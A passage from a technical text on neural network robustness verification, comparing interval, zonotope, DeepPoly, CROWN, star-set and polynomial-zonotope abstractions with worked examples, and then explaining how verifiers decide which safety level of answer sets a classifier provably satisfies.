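The unstable neuron needs an approximation, because no expression of this form equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose the neuron's input z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The graph of the ReLU on this range runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies on or above the graph. It has slope λ = u/(u − l), which is between 0 and 1. The parallel line through the origin lies on or below the graph, since λz ≤ 0 when z is negative and λz ≤ z when z is positive. Therefore

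λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λl.

The output lies in a band between two parallel lines, and one new noise symbol can describe the position within the band. With μ = −λl/2 = −ul/(2(u − l)), the abstract step is

h = λz + μ + με_new.

For h₂, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, which gives

h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃.

Now y₁ − y₂ = 1 + h₂ = 1.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃. Its minimum is 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5, so class 1 always scores higher than class 2. The zonotope also gives y₁ − y₃ = 1 + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, whose range of [−0.5, 2.5] is exact.

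The bound of 0.5 is weaker than both the true minimum of 1 and the bound from intervals with the subtraction trick. This is because the lower line of the band drops to −0.5 near z = −1, so the expression for h₂ ranges over [−0.5, 1] even though a ReLU output can't be negative. So neither domain is always better, and a verifier can reasonably compute both and use the tighter bound for each quantity.

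The slope can also be chosen. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, consider every band with two parallel sides of slope λ between 0 and 1. If λ is at most u/(u − l), the narrowest sound band has area (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. Above that value, the area is λ(−l)(u − l), which grows with λ. The area is therefore smallest at λ = u/(u − l), the slope used above.

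Minimal area is only a rule of thumb. With λ = 0, the band for h₂ is the plain range [0, 1]. This band has twice the area but gives the exact bound, y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1. The same choice weakens the lower bound on y₁ − y₃ from −0.5 to −1.5. Goubault and Putot note that many of these approximations are not comparable, since none lies inside another.

### AI2 and DeepZ

Researchers brought zonotopes to neural networks in two steps. The first was *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), an analyser that works with any abstract domain offering three operations: applying a weighted sum, cutting a set along a linear condition, and enclosing the union of two sets. It represents each layer as a series of linear functions with conditions attached. A ReLU returns z if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch of an image, has one case for each value that could be the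 largest. A convolutional layer is equivalent to a large weight matrix with many repeated entries, so it needs no new operation.

AI2 handles a ReLU by cutting the set at z = 0, processing the two parts separately and enclosing the union of the results in one set. With zonotopes, both the cut and the union lose precision. In the worked network, the possible pairs of h₁ and x₁ − x₂ form a diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). Cutting it at x₁ − x₂ = 0 leaves two triangles. A triangle is not a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry, so AI2 has to enclose each one in a larger zonotope.

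Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on ten images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They let each pixel with brightness at least 1 − δ brighten independently to any value up to 1. For one image of an 8, with δ = 0.085, this affects 84 pixels and allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images in 64-bit arithmetic. AI2 proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with intervals, and still stronger ones with unions of several zonotopes. It could analyse a convolutional network with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks of at least 1,200 neurons, it took a few minutes where Reluplex, a complete verifier, took hours. Brightening is a fairly mild test, however, because pixels below the threshold stay fixed, so the input region has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels.

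The second step was DeepZ, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built around the formula with λ and μ. It replaces AI2's cut and union with one direct calculation per neuron, which takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ was faster than AI2 and considerably more precise. It proved as many properties as Fast-Lin, the linear-bound method from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), and ran up to 2.5 times faster.

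Singh and colleagues then let every pixel vary by up to ε in the first 100 test images of each dataset. The networks in this table were all trained with DiffAI, a method for defending against such disturbances.

| Network | Hidden units | ε | Properties proven | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| Same network | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| Same network | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
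| MNIST, larger convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The size of the network affects these results less than the radius and the images do. The largest MNIST network does as well at ε = 0.1 as one with fewer than half as many units, while the CIFAR-10 network reaches only 50% at a radius about 17 times smaller. A larger radius also slows the analysis, since it makes more neurons unstable and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol. Because of how these networks were trained, the figures are weak evidence of what DeepZ can prove for an ordinary network of the same size.

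DeepZ also accounts for rounding in its own arithmetic. It stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the computed zonotope still contains every exact result.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

A zonotope's lower line had to dip below zero because the sides of its band must be parallel. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, which drops this requirement. For every neuron, DeepPoly stores a numerical range and one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons.

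The upper bound for an unstable neuron is the same line as before, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower bounds h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z both hold, and together with the upper line they would enclose the ReLU in a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains its graph. DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound, because with both, each calculation through the neuron would have to cover two alternatives, and the number of combinations could double with every unstable neuron.

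DeepPoly picks the lower bound that leaves the smaller area. The area is u(u − l)/2 with h ≥ 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with h ≥ z, so it uses h ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and h ≥ z otherwise. (Goubault and Putot describe both shapes as smaller than the zonotope's band. The band has area −lu, and these formulas show that this holds only for the better of the two. When u = −l, all three areas are equal.)

In the worked network u = −l = 1, so DeepPoly uses h ≥ 0 and gets

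0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5.

The lower bound immediately gives y₁ − y₂ = 1 + h₂ ≥ 1, the exact minimum. For y₁ − y₃ = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5, the coefficient of h₂ is negative, so the smallest value of the difference depends on the largest value of h₂. Substituting the upper bound for h₂ and x₁ + x₂ for h₁ gives

y₁ − y₃ ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5,

which is also exact. The x₁ terms cancel because the substitution happens before any numbers go in.

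Back-substitution bounds an expression through any number of layers. To find a lower bound, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound. These bounds are written in terms of the previous layer, so the verifier repeats the step until only inputs remain, then inserts their limits. To find an upper bound, it swaps the roles of the lower and upper bounds.

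Urban shows why going all the way back matters, by adding a layer to the network with inputs x and y whose intervals were too loose in the introduction. That network computed A = p − q − 14, with values in [2, 8], and B = 0.5p − 1.5q − 8, with values in [−1, 1]. The new outputs are D = ReLU(B) and C = 0.5A − 2D + 1, and the property is that C always exceeds D. The neuron D is unstable and lies between 0 and 1. Its upper bound is D ≤ 0.5B + 0.5, so

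- in terms of A and B, C ≥ 0.5A − B,
- in terms of p and q, C ≥ q + 1,
- in terms of the inputs, C ≥ 0.5x + 0.5y + 2.

If the verifier stopped at the first line and inserted the ranges of A and B, it would get C ≥ 1 − 1 = 0, which is too low to prove that C is greater than D. Continuing to the inputs gives C ≥ 2, which proves the property because D is at most 1. Urban compares this with a simpler method that also carries formulas forward but replaces each unstable neuron with a new, unrelated variable. That method gives C in [0, 5] and D in [0, 1], which leaves the property undecided.

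The bounds are not always exact. In the DeepPoly paper's running example, the inputs range over [−1, 1] and a neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Intervals give an upper bound of 4 and back-substitution gives 3, but the sum never exceeds 2. Both upper lines are loosest where the true sum is small, and DeepPoly treats the two neurons separately.

### Choosing the lower slope

CROWN, which is the basis of the verifier α,β-CROWN, also propagates linear bounds in this way. The lower bound need not have slope 0 or 1: the line h ≥ αz is sound for any α between 0 and 1, for the same reason that λz was. In the worked network,

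y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1 + α(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 1 − α.

A slope of 0 gives the exact bound of 1, a slope of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a slope of 1 gives only 0. The zonotope's bound is 0.5 because its band has a slope of 0.5.

No single slope is best for every question. Suppose another output computed h₂ − (x₁ − x₂), which is never negative. Its lower bound is then α − 1, so slope 1 would be exact and slope 0 would give −1. DeepPoly chooses the slope by area, without regard to the property being proved. Kaulen and colleagues report, from the developers' description, that α-CROWN instead improves the slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step optimisation method similar to that used to train networks. It adjusts the bounds on intermediate layers together with those on the final layer. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

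### Star sets

A star set is a zonotope with extra linear conditions on its noise symbols. In the notation of Goubault and Putot, it is the set of all points

c + Gε, where every εᵢ lies in [−1, 1] and Cε ≤ d.

The vector c is the centre, and the matrix G holds the coefficients of the noise symbols. The conditions Cε ≤ d can cut off any part of the zonotope along a flat face, so star sets are as expressive as general polyhedra. Weighted sums are as easy to compute as for zonotopes, because they change only c and G.

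Star sets can represent the effect of a ReLU exactly if the analysis splits the set at each unstable neuron. In the worked network, x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ is non-negative exactly when ε₁ ≥ ε₂, so the set splits into two stars:

- Where ε₁ ≥ ε₂, h₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂, and so y₂ = 1 + ε₂.
- Where ε₁ ≤ ε₂, h₂ = 0, and so y₂ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂.

In both, y₂ lies in [0, 2], its true range. None of the other methods so far finds the lower limit of 0. Even the full triangle around the ReLU gives a lower limit of −0.5, because at the input (0, 0) it allows h₂ to be as large as 0.5 when the real value is 0.

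We can also use the stars to find which inputs cause a given answer. In the second star, class 3 never beats class 1. In the first, y₁ − y₃ = 3x₂ − x₁ + 0.5, which is negative when x₁ > 3x₂ + 0.5. Class 3 therefore wins on a triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1/6), which covers 1/24 of the input region. NNV, one of the entrants that Kaulen and colleagues describe, can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs from star sets in this way.

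| Quantity | Intervals | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Star sets with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y₂ | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 2] | [−0.5, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y₃ | [0.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |
| y₁ − y₂ | [−1, 4] | [0.5, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| y₁ − y₃ | [−1.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 2.5] |

The interval column comes from subtracting the computed ranges directly, without the trick. Intervals leave classes 1, 2 and 3 in the answer set, while the other three methods leave only classes 1 and 3. No sound method can remove class 3, because the network outputs it at (1, 0). Whether the answer set {1, 3} is acceptable depends on the safety levels.

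The exact method can double the number of stars at every unstable neuron. For each star, it must also solve linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear conditions, to find out which neurons are unstable and which cases are impossible. An approximate version avoids the doubling by enclosing each ReLU in its triangle, which a star can represent with one new symbol and three conditions.

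Hybrid zonotopes, a related design, add symbols that can only be −1 or 1, so a single object represents both cases of every ReLU. Goubault and Putot note that an object with k such symbols still represents up to 2ᵏ separate sets. The representation is compact, but a verifier still has to search those sets when it checks a property.

### Polynomial zonotopes

All the shapes so far are convex, at least until the analysis splits them. The graph of a ReLU bends, so any convex set containing it must also contain the space between its two arms. Polynomial zonotopes, which Goubault and Putot list among the non-convex abstractions, can follow the bend more closely. They allow products and powers of noise symbols, such as ε₁ε₂ or ε₁², as well as plain multiples.

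In the worked network, let z = x₁ − x₂. The difference between ReLU(z) and the curve 0.5z + 0.5z² is (|z| − z²)/2, which lies between 0 and 1/8 when z is in [−1, 1]. One sound description of the neuron is therefore

h₂ = 0.5z + 0.5z² + 1/16 + (1/16)ε₃.

This is a curved band with a vertical thickness of 1/8, compared with 1/2 for the zonotope's straight band. The new description gives y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.875 and y₂ ≥ −0.125, while the zonotope gives lower bounds of 0.5 and −0.5.

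Those figures require finding the true minimum of a quadratic expression. For an ordinary zonotope this takes a single sum, but for polynomials it can be hard. Suppose the analysis instead expands z² into noise symbols and bounds each term separately. It then gets

h₂ = 1/16 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.125ε₁² − 0.25ε₁ε₂ + 0.125ε₂² + (1/16)ε₃ ≥ −0.75,

and y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.25, which is worse than the zonotope's bound. The number of terms also grows quickly, because squaring an expression with p terms produces roughly p²/2 of them. A practical tool has to merge the small terms from time to time and lose some precision.

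### Softmax, attention and other operations

Many networks contain operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs, and each one needs its own sound abstract step. For the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), Singh and colleagues use another band with parallel sides in DeepZ. The sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so on [l, u] its slope is never below λ = min(σ′(l), σ′(u)). It therefore rises at least as fast as a line of slope λ, which means

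σ(l) + λ(z − l) ≤ σ(z) ≤ σ(u) + λ(z − u).

The same argument works for tanh and other S-shaped functions.

Softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(yᵢ) by the sum of these terms over all classes. The verifier can leave out a softmax at the end of a classifier if the property concerns only which class comes first, because softmax doesn't change that. If the property concerns the probabilities, it helps to rewrite softmax in terms of differences between scores, so that the verifier can use known relations between them. With two classes, the probability of the first is σ(y₁ − y₂). The interval range [−1, 4] for y₁ − y₂ guarantees a probability of at least 0.27, the zonotope's bound guarantees at least 0.62, and DeepPoly's guarantees at least 0.73.

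Attention is harder. It is the operation by which Transformer networks, including language models, weigh different parts of their input against each other. It uses softmax in the middle of the network, where the verifier can't remove it, and it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. A product of two zonotope expressions is not a zonotope expression. For example, with the inputs of the worked network,

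x₁x₂ = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₁ε₂.

Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1, and the analysis writes them as x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ vary independently over [−1, 1]. Their product contains the term ε₁ε₂. If the analysis replaces that term with a new independent symbol, the computed range of xy becomes [−0.5, 1], although xy is never negative. A polynomial zonotope can keep the ε₁ε₂ term and so represent the product exactly.

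Two of the tools in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, support Transformers according to their developers. α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds, and PyRAT uses several zonotope-based domains. PyRAT's developers also list softmax as supported. A tool supports an operation if it has a sound way to approximate it, but the approximation may be too loose to prove anything useful about a particular network.

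Deriving these steps by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers have begun to automate it. The 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues includes the synthesis of new abstract transformers among current approaches. (An abstract transformer is the abstract step h♯ from the introduction and is unrelated to Transformer networks.) The monograph also has a section on synthesising precise analysers for automatic differentiation, the method that computes a network's gradients. To find the sigmoid band above, for example, a program would start from a template of two parallel lines and choose coefficients that are sound for every range [l, u] and leave as little area as possible between the lines. DeepZ's designers solved this problem by hand for three functions.

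### Which domain to use

The computing requirements below are for a layer with n neurons and n inputs. An ordinary forward pass through such a layer takes about n² multiplications.

| Domain | What it keeps | What it loses | Cost of one layer | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range for each neuron | All relations between neurons | About 2n² | Small regions, or a quick first attempt |
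| Zonotopes | Linear dependence on shared noise symbols | The zero lower limit of an unstable ReLU | About pn², with p noise symbols | Many quantities to bound in one forward pass |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | One lower and one upper linear bound per neuron | The other lower bound, and joint behaviour of unstable neurons | Up to about kn³ for layer k | Specific comparisons between outputs, especially on a graphics processor |
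| Star sets with splitting | The exact reachable set | Nothing | About pn² for each star, plus linear programs | Few unstable neurons, or a need to know all failing inputs |
| Polynomial zonotopes | Curvature and products | A narrow error band, and small terms after merging | Like zonotopes, but with many more terms | Smooth functions and products, where straight bands are too wide |

The figure for linear bounds is so high because each neuron in a new layer requires its own back-substitution through all the earlier layers to the inputs. Comparing two final scores requires back-substituting only one expression, which takes about kn² operations. Most of the computation goes into bounding intermediate neurons, because the line for each unstable ReLU depends on its limits l and u.

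The table omits general polyhedra, the classical choice for precise program analysis. Gehr and colleagues compare them with the other domains by enclosing four points in the plane. The smallest box contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, their zonotope seven, and their polyhedron five. But many operations on polyhedra need both a list of faces and a list of corners, and converting one into the other can take exponential time. For example, a box around an image with 784 pixels has 1,568 faces and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Singh and colleagues also note in the monograph that the classical domains suit networks badly, partly because networks have so many nonlinear steps.

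A tool can use more than one domain. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose star-set approximation, then a tighter one, and uses exact splitting only if both fail. The verifier nnenum also uses several levels of abstraction, including star sets, zonotopes and linear bounds.

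## Deciding which safety level is proven

After bounding the scores, a verifier must find the answer set and round it up to a safety level. Both steps take little computation compared with bounding the scores, and the same bounds work for every level in the hierarchy. However, one wrong comparison sign makes the verifier unsound, and comparing scores only in pairs can miss a proof that the bounds support.

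### The answer set

Suppose the analysis shows that the score yᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ] for every class i. If another class j has lⱼ > uᵢ, then yⱼ > yᵢ on every input in the region, so class i can never have the highest score. Marzari and colleagues discard every class ruled out this way and keep the rest as the answer set.

Their procedure compares the classes pair by pair, but comparing each class's upper bound with the highest lower bound gives the same result. Let m be the largest of the lⱼ. Class i stays in the answer set exactly when uᵢ ≥ m. The answer set is never empty, because the class whose lower bound is m has an upper bound of at least m.

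Two classes can have overlapping ranges even when one of them cannot win. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, y₁ lies in [−3.6, 3.2], y₂ in [3.5, 15.5], y₃ in [3.4, 6.7], y₄ in [−11, −0.5] and y₅ in [3.2, 18.2]. The ranges of y₁ and y₅ share the value 3.2, so these two ranges alone allow c₁ to tie with c₅. But y₂ is always at least 3.5, which rules out c₁ and c₄ and leaves {c₂, c₃, c₅} as the answer set.

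The verifier then chooses the smallest level that contains the answer set. If only the set of all possible answers contains it, Marzari and colleagues label the outcome "unsafe". "Undecided" would be more accurate, because loose bounds can produce this outcome for a network that never gives a bad answer.

### Why the comparison must be strict

In their text, Marzari and colleagues discard a class when its upper bound is less than another class's lower bound. Their pseudocode uses the condition uᵢ ≤ lⱼ, which also discards class i when the two bounds are equal, and Marzari repeats this condition in the thesis.

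Suppose the scores of c₁ and c₂ both equal 1 on the whole region, so that l₁ = u₁ = l₂ = u₂ = 1. The pseudocode compares each class with all the others, including those it has already removed, so it removes c₁ because u₁ ≤ l₂ and then c₂ because u₂ ≤ l₁. The answer set is then empty, and an empty set fits inside every level, so the verifier reports the strictest level as proven. If the only acceptable answer is a third class whose score is always 0, the verifier has certified a network that is wrong on every input in the region.

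The set can be empty only if at least two scores are constant and tie for the highest value. That is unlikely in a trained network, although a network with a ReLU after its last layer can output zero for every class. A smaller error, removing a class that the program can still answer, can occur when two ranges only touch. For example, if y₁ = x and y₂ = 1, with x between 0 and 1, the pseudocode removes c₁ because u₁ = l₂ = 1. But at x = 1 the scores tie, and a program that resolves ties in favour of the first class answers c₁.

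A verifier can handle ties exactly if the network's tie-breaking rule is known. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes the rule that the winning class must score at least as high as every earlier class and strictly higher than every later one. Ties therefore go to the later class, so a verifier can safely discard class i when uᵢ ≤ lⱼ for a later class j, but needs uᵢ < lⱼ for an earlier one. Without a known rule, the strict comparison is safe because at worst it keeps a class that the network never picks.

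### The five-output example

Marzari and colleagues apply the procedure to their toy network with five answers. Its levels are {c₂, c₃, c₅}, then {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₅}, then all five answers. Marzari's thesis gives the weights. The hidden neurons are

- h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃),
- h₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃),
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + 5x₃),

and the scores are

- y₁ = 3.8 + 0.5h₁ − h₂ + 0.1h₃,
- y₂ = 3.5 + 0.5h₁ + h₂ + h₃,
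- y₃ = 3.4 + 0.1h₂ + 0.5h₃,
- y₄ = −2 − 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ − h₃,
- y₅ = 3.2 + h₁ + h₂ + h₃.

In the original input region, x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1] and x₃ lies in [0.8, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives the hidden neurons the ranges [0.6, 6], [0, 2.2] and [4, 6]. Reducing the lower limit on x₃ from 0.8 to 0 widens these ranges to [0, 6], [0, 3] and [0, 6].

| Score | x₃ in [0.8, 1] | x₃ in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
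| y₁ | [2.3, 7.4] | [0.8, 7.4] |
| y₂ | [7.8, 14.7] | [3.5, 15.5] |
| y₃ | [5.4, 6.62] | [3.4, 6.7] |
| y₄ | [−11, −5.2] | [−11, −0.5] |
| y₅ | [7.8, 17.4] | [3.2, 18.2] |

In the original region the highest lower bound is 7.8, and only y₂ and y₅ can reach it. The answer set {c₂, c₅} fits inside the strictest level, so the network is safe. In the wider region the highest lower bound drops to 3.5, which removes only c₄. The answer set is now {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₅}, and the network is abstract safe.

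On the first result, Marzari and colleagues say that the network will choose c₂ or c₅, but that we do not know which. However, the weights give y₅ − y₂ = 0.5h₁ − 0.3, and h₁ is at least 0.6, so c₅ never scores below c₂. The two tie only at the input (0, 1, 0.8), where both score 10. If the network resolves ties in favour of the earlier class, it chooses c₂ there and c₅ everywhere else, so a verifier would be wrong to discard c₂ just because it never scores higher than c₅.

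### Widening one input at a time

Changing x₃ alone lowered the level from safe to abstract safe. Marzari and colleagues use such changes to rank the inputs by their effect on safety. They widen one input's range by 0.8, leave the others unchanged, repeat the analysis, and compare the resulting levels.

| Change to the region | Highest y₁ | Highest lower bound | Answer set | Verdict from intervals |
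|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 7.8 | {c₂, c₅} | Safe |
| x₃ down to 0 | 7.4 | 3.5 | {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₅} | Abstract safe |
| x₁ up to 1.8 | 9.08 | 7.8 | {c₁, c₂, c₅} | Abstract safe |
| x₂ up to 1.8 | 7.4 | 7.5 | {c₂, c₅} | Safe |

Marzari and colleagues print the same ranges for the change to x₂ as for the original region. The recalculated bounds in the last row give the same verdict, but the margin that excludes c₁ shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1.

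They conclude that x₁ and x₃ affect safety equally and that x₂ affects it less. x₃ does have an effect, since at (0, 0, 0) the scores are 3.8, 3.5, 3.4, −2 and 3.2, so the network chooses c₁. Marzari and colleagues confirmed this with a tool that maps which parts of the input region lead to which answers. It found a small part where the network chooses c₁.

The effect of x₁ is an artefact of the interval bounds. The difference between the scores of c₂ and c₁ is

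y₂ − y₁ = 2h₂ + 0.9h₃ − 0.3.

When x₃ is at least 0.8 and x₁ is not negative, h₃ is at least 4 and the difference is at least 3.3, so raising x₁ cannot make c₁ win. The upper bound of 9.08 on y₁ comes from the input (1.8, 0, 1), where y₂ is 14.9. Interval arithmetic compares 9.08 with the lowest value of y₂, which occurs at a different input. By the same formula, x₂ has no effect on whether c₁ can win in this region. Marzari's thesis keeps the test on x₃ but leaves out the comparison with the other two inputs.

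A ranking from this method can reflect how loose the bounds are as much as how the network behaves. It also depends on how far the analyst widens each range. For c₁ to win, x₁ + 5x₃ must be less than 1/3, which requires x₃ < 1/15, so widening x₃ by 0.7 would have left the network safe. It seems more informative to search for the largest widening of each input at which the verifier can still prove the strictest level. Here that is about 0.73 for lowering x₃, and there is no limit for raising x₁ or x₂. Inputs with different units would still need a common scale, and widening them one at a time can miss failures that require two inputs to change together.

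### Verdicts on the four-output network

The network used to compare the abstract domains shows how tighter bounds change the level. Suppose the analyst prefers c₁ but can tolerate c₃, so the levels are

{c₁} ⊂ {c₁, c₃} ⊂ {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄}.

Interval arithmetic left the answer set {c₁, c₂, c₃}. This fits only the last level, so intervals prove nothing here.

A verifier can instead bound the differences between scores and discard class i if, for some j, yⱼ − yᵢ is positive throughout the region. Linear bounds already showed that c₁ always scores higher than c₂, which leaves {c₁, c₃} and proves the second level. This method cannot produce an empty answer set either. At any input in the region, no class scores strictly higher than the top-scoring class, so sound bounds cannot eliminate that class.

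Only the strictest level, {c₁}, remains to be checked. At the input (1, 0), the network's scores are 2, 0, 2.5 and −1, so it outputs c₃ and fails that level. This settles which level the network satisfies, and the verifier did not have to compute the boundary between the inputs that give c₁ and those that give c₃.

### When only the group wins

Pairwise differences can fail even when the level holds and the bounds are exact. Consider a network with one input x in [0, 1] and the scores

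y₁ = x, y₂ = 1 − x, y₃ = 0.4.

Suppose the level is {c₁, c₂}. The larger of x and 1 − x is always at least 0.5, so c₃ never has the highest score. But c₁ scores below c₃ when x is below 0.4, and c₂ scores below c₃ when x is above 0.6. Since neither scores above c₃ on the whole region, pairwise comparison leaves all three classes in the answer set and fails to prove the level.

The average of y₁ and y₂ is always 0.5, which is higher than c₃'s score at every input. The larger of y₁ and y₂ is never below their average, so c₃ never has the highest score.

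The same argument works for a group of any size and for unequal weights. Let L be the level and j a class outside it. Choose weights wᵢ ≥ 0 for the classes in L, adding up to 1. If

Σ wᵢyᵢ − yⱼ > 0 for every input in the region,

then the best score in L always exceeds yⱼ, since no weighted average can exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. To prove the level, the verifier needs suitable weights for each class outside L, and the weights can differ from one outside class to the next. A pairwise comparison is the special case in which one class has all the weight.

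In the example, a weight w on y₁ and 1 − w on y₂ gives a margin of 0.6 − w at x = 0 and w − 0.4 at x = 1. Any w between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore proves the level, and w = 0.5 gives the largest margin, 0.1.

For fixed weights, the left-hand side is a single linear combination of scores, so a verifier that uses linear bounds can bound it like any other difference, by substituting back to the inputs. The weights are similar to the slope α in the lower bound αz for a ReLU. ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, and αz is a weighted average of the two, with weights α and 1 − α. As with the slopes, any valid choice of weights gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for better weights and stop at any time.

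Verifiers can also express the group condition exactly, without weights. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) adds layers to the end of the network that turn a property into a single number, so that a positive minimum proves the property and a negative one yields a counterexample. It represents "or" by a maximum and "and" by a minimum. For a level L, the number to minimise is

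min over j outside L of max over i in L of (yᵢ − yⱼ).

A later version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), points out that one procedure can then handle a property with several "or" clauses, whereas earlier work had split it into separate queries. But the verifier also has to approximate the maximum, which is another nonlinear operation. The weighted average is one way to do that, since it is a linear lower bound on the maximum.

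### Why the best weights lose nothing

Replacing the maximum with an average loses no precision if the verifier uses a linear relaxation and finds the best weights.

A linear relaxation describes the network by linear conditions, such as the three sides of the triangle around each unstable ReLU. Let Z be the set of all combinations of inputs, neuron values and scores that satisfy these conditions. Z contains every combination the network can produce, along with some it cannot. Z is convex, and it is bounded because the input region is. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) constructs such a set by replacing each activation function with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains its graph.

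The best margin over class j that anyone can prove from Z alone is

v = min over z in Z of max over i in L of (yᵢ − yⱼ).

If v is positive, at least one member of L scores higher than class j at every point in Z, and therefore on every real input. If v is zero or negative, Z contains a point where class j scores at least as high as every member of L. That point may not correspond to any real input, but the relaxation cannot exclude it.

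The largest of several numbers is also their largest weighted average, because one can put all the weight on the largest. So

v = min over z of max over w of Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − yⱼ).

In this expression the weights can adapt to each point z. The weighted test is more restrictive, because it has to fix the weights before it looks for the worst point:

max over w of min over z of Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − yⱼ).

This value can never exceed v. The two values are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the points and the weights each range over a closed, bounded, convex set and the expression is linear in each when the other is fixed. One fixed set of weights therefore achieves the margin v.

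The theorem doesn't apply to the network itself, because its true behaviour rarely forms a convex set. For example, take one input t between −1 and 1 and the scores

y₁ = 1 − 3ReLU(−t), y₂ = 1 − 3ReLU(t), y₃ = 0.

At every input at least one of the first two scores is 1, so c₃ never has the highest score. But with weight w on y₁, the average is 1 − 3w at t = −1 and 3w − 2 at t = 1. The first is positive only if w is below 1/3, and the second only if w is above 2/3, so no fixed choice of weights makes both averages positive.

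No convex relaxation can prove this level over the whole region. It contains the true behaviour at t = −1 and t = 1, so it must also contain the point halfway between them, where y₁ and y₂ are both −0.5 and c₃ wins. The verifier has to split the region at t = 0, so that it can put all the weight on y₂ where t is negative and on y₁ where t is positive.

### Searching for a counterexample instead

The weighted test can also be understood in terms of counterexamples. An input can violate the level through class j only if yᵢ ≤ yⱼ for every i in L. These inequalities define a region of scores with flat sides, which fits the problem that *PEREGRiNN* (2020) addresses, namely whether any allowed input reaches a given convex polytope of outputs.

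In the example with x and 1 − x, a counterexample would need x ≤ 0.4 and 1 − x ≤ 0.4. Adding these gives 1 ≤ 0.8, which is impossible. Multiplying the conditions by weights and adding them is the same calculation as the weighted test, and a contradiction proves that class j cannot win.

A verifier can also use the conditions earlier in the calculation. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) presents INVPROP, an extension of linear bound propagation that tightens the bounds on intermediate neurons by considering only inputs that could lead to the outputs in question. Ordinary propagation bounds each layer using only the layers before it, whereas INVPROP also uses the layers after it. A coarse level adds conditions to each remaining way to fail, and INVPROP can use these to tighten the bounds further. But the tightened bounds are valid only for that query, so a verifier cannot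 reuse them for a different outside class or for an ordinary answer set.

### One test per class for all levels

The verifier can run the weighted test once for each of the n classes instead of repeating it for every level. For class j, it allows weights on all the other classes and discards j from the answer set if some weighted average of their scores always exceeds yⱼ. Each of the n tests needs its own search for weights. The verifier can then round the resulting answer set up to a level as before.

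If the weights are optimal, this answer set proves every level that separate tests on the same relaxation could prove. If a level L fails its separate tests, Z contains a point where some class outside L scores at least as high as every class in L. The highest-scoring outside class at that point scores at least as high as every other class, so no weighted average can remove it from the answer set. The answer set therefore doesn't fit inside L.

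For the scores x, 1 − x and 0.4, the improved answer set is {c₁, c₂}, while pairwise comparison leaves all three classes. It is reasonable to compare the ranges first, then bound the pairwise differences, and search for weights only for the remaining classes that would make the level coarser.

### Carrying a verdict from one level to another

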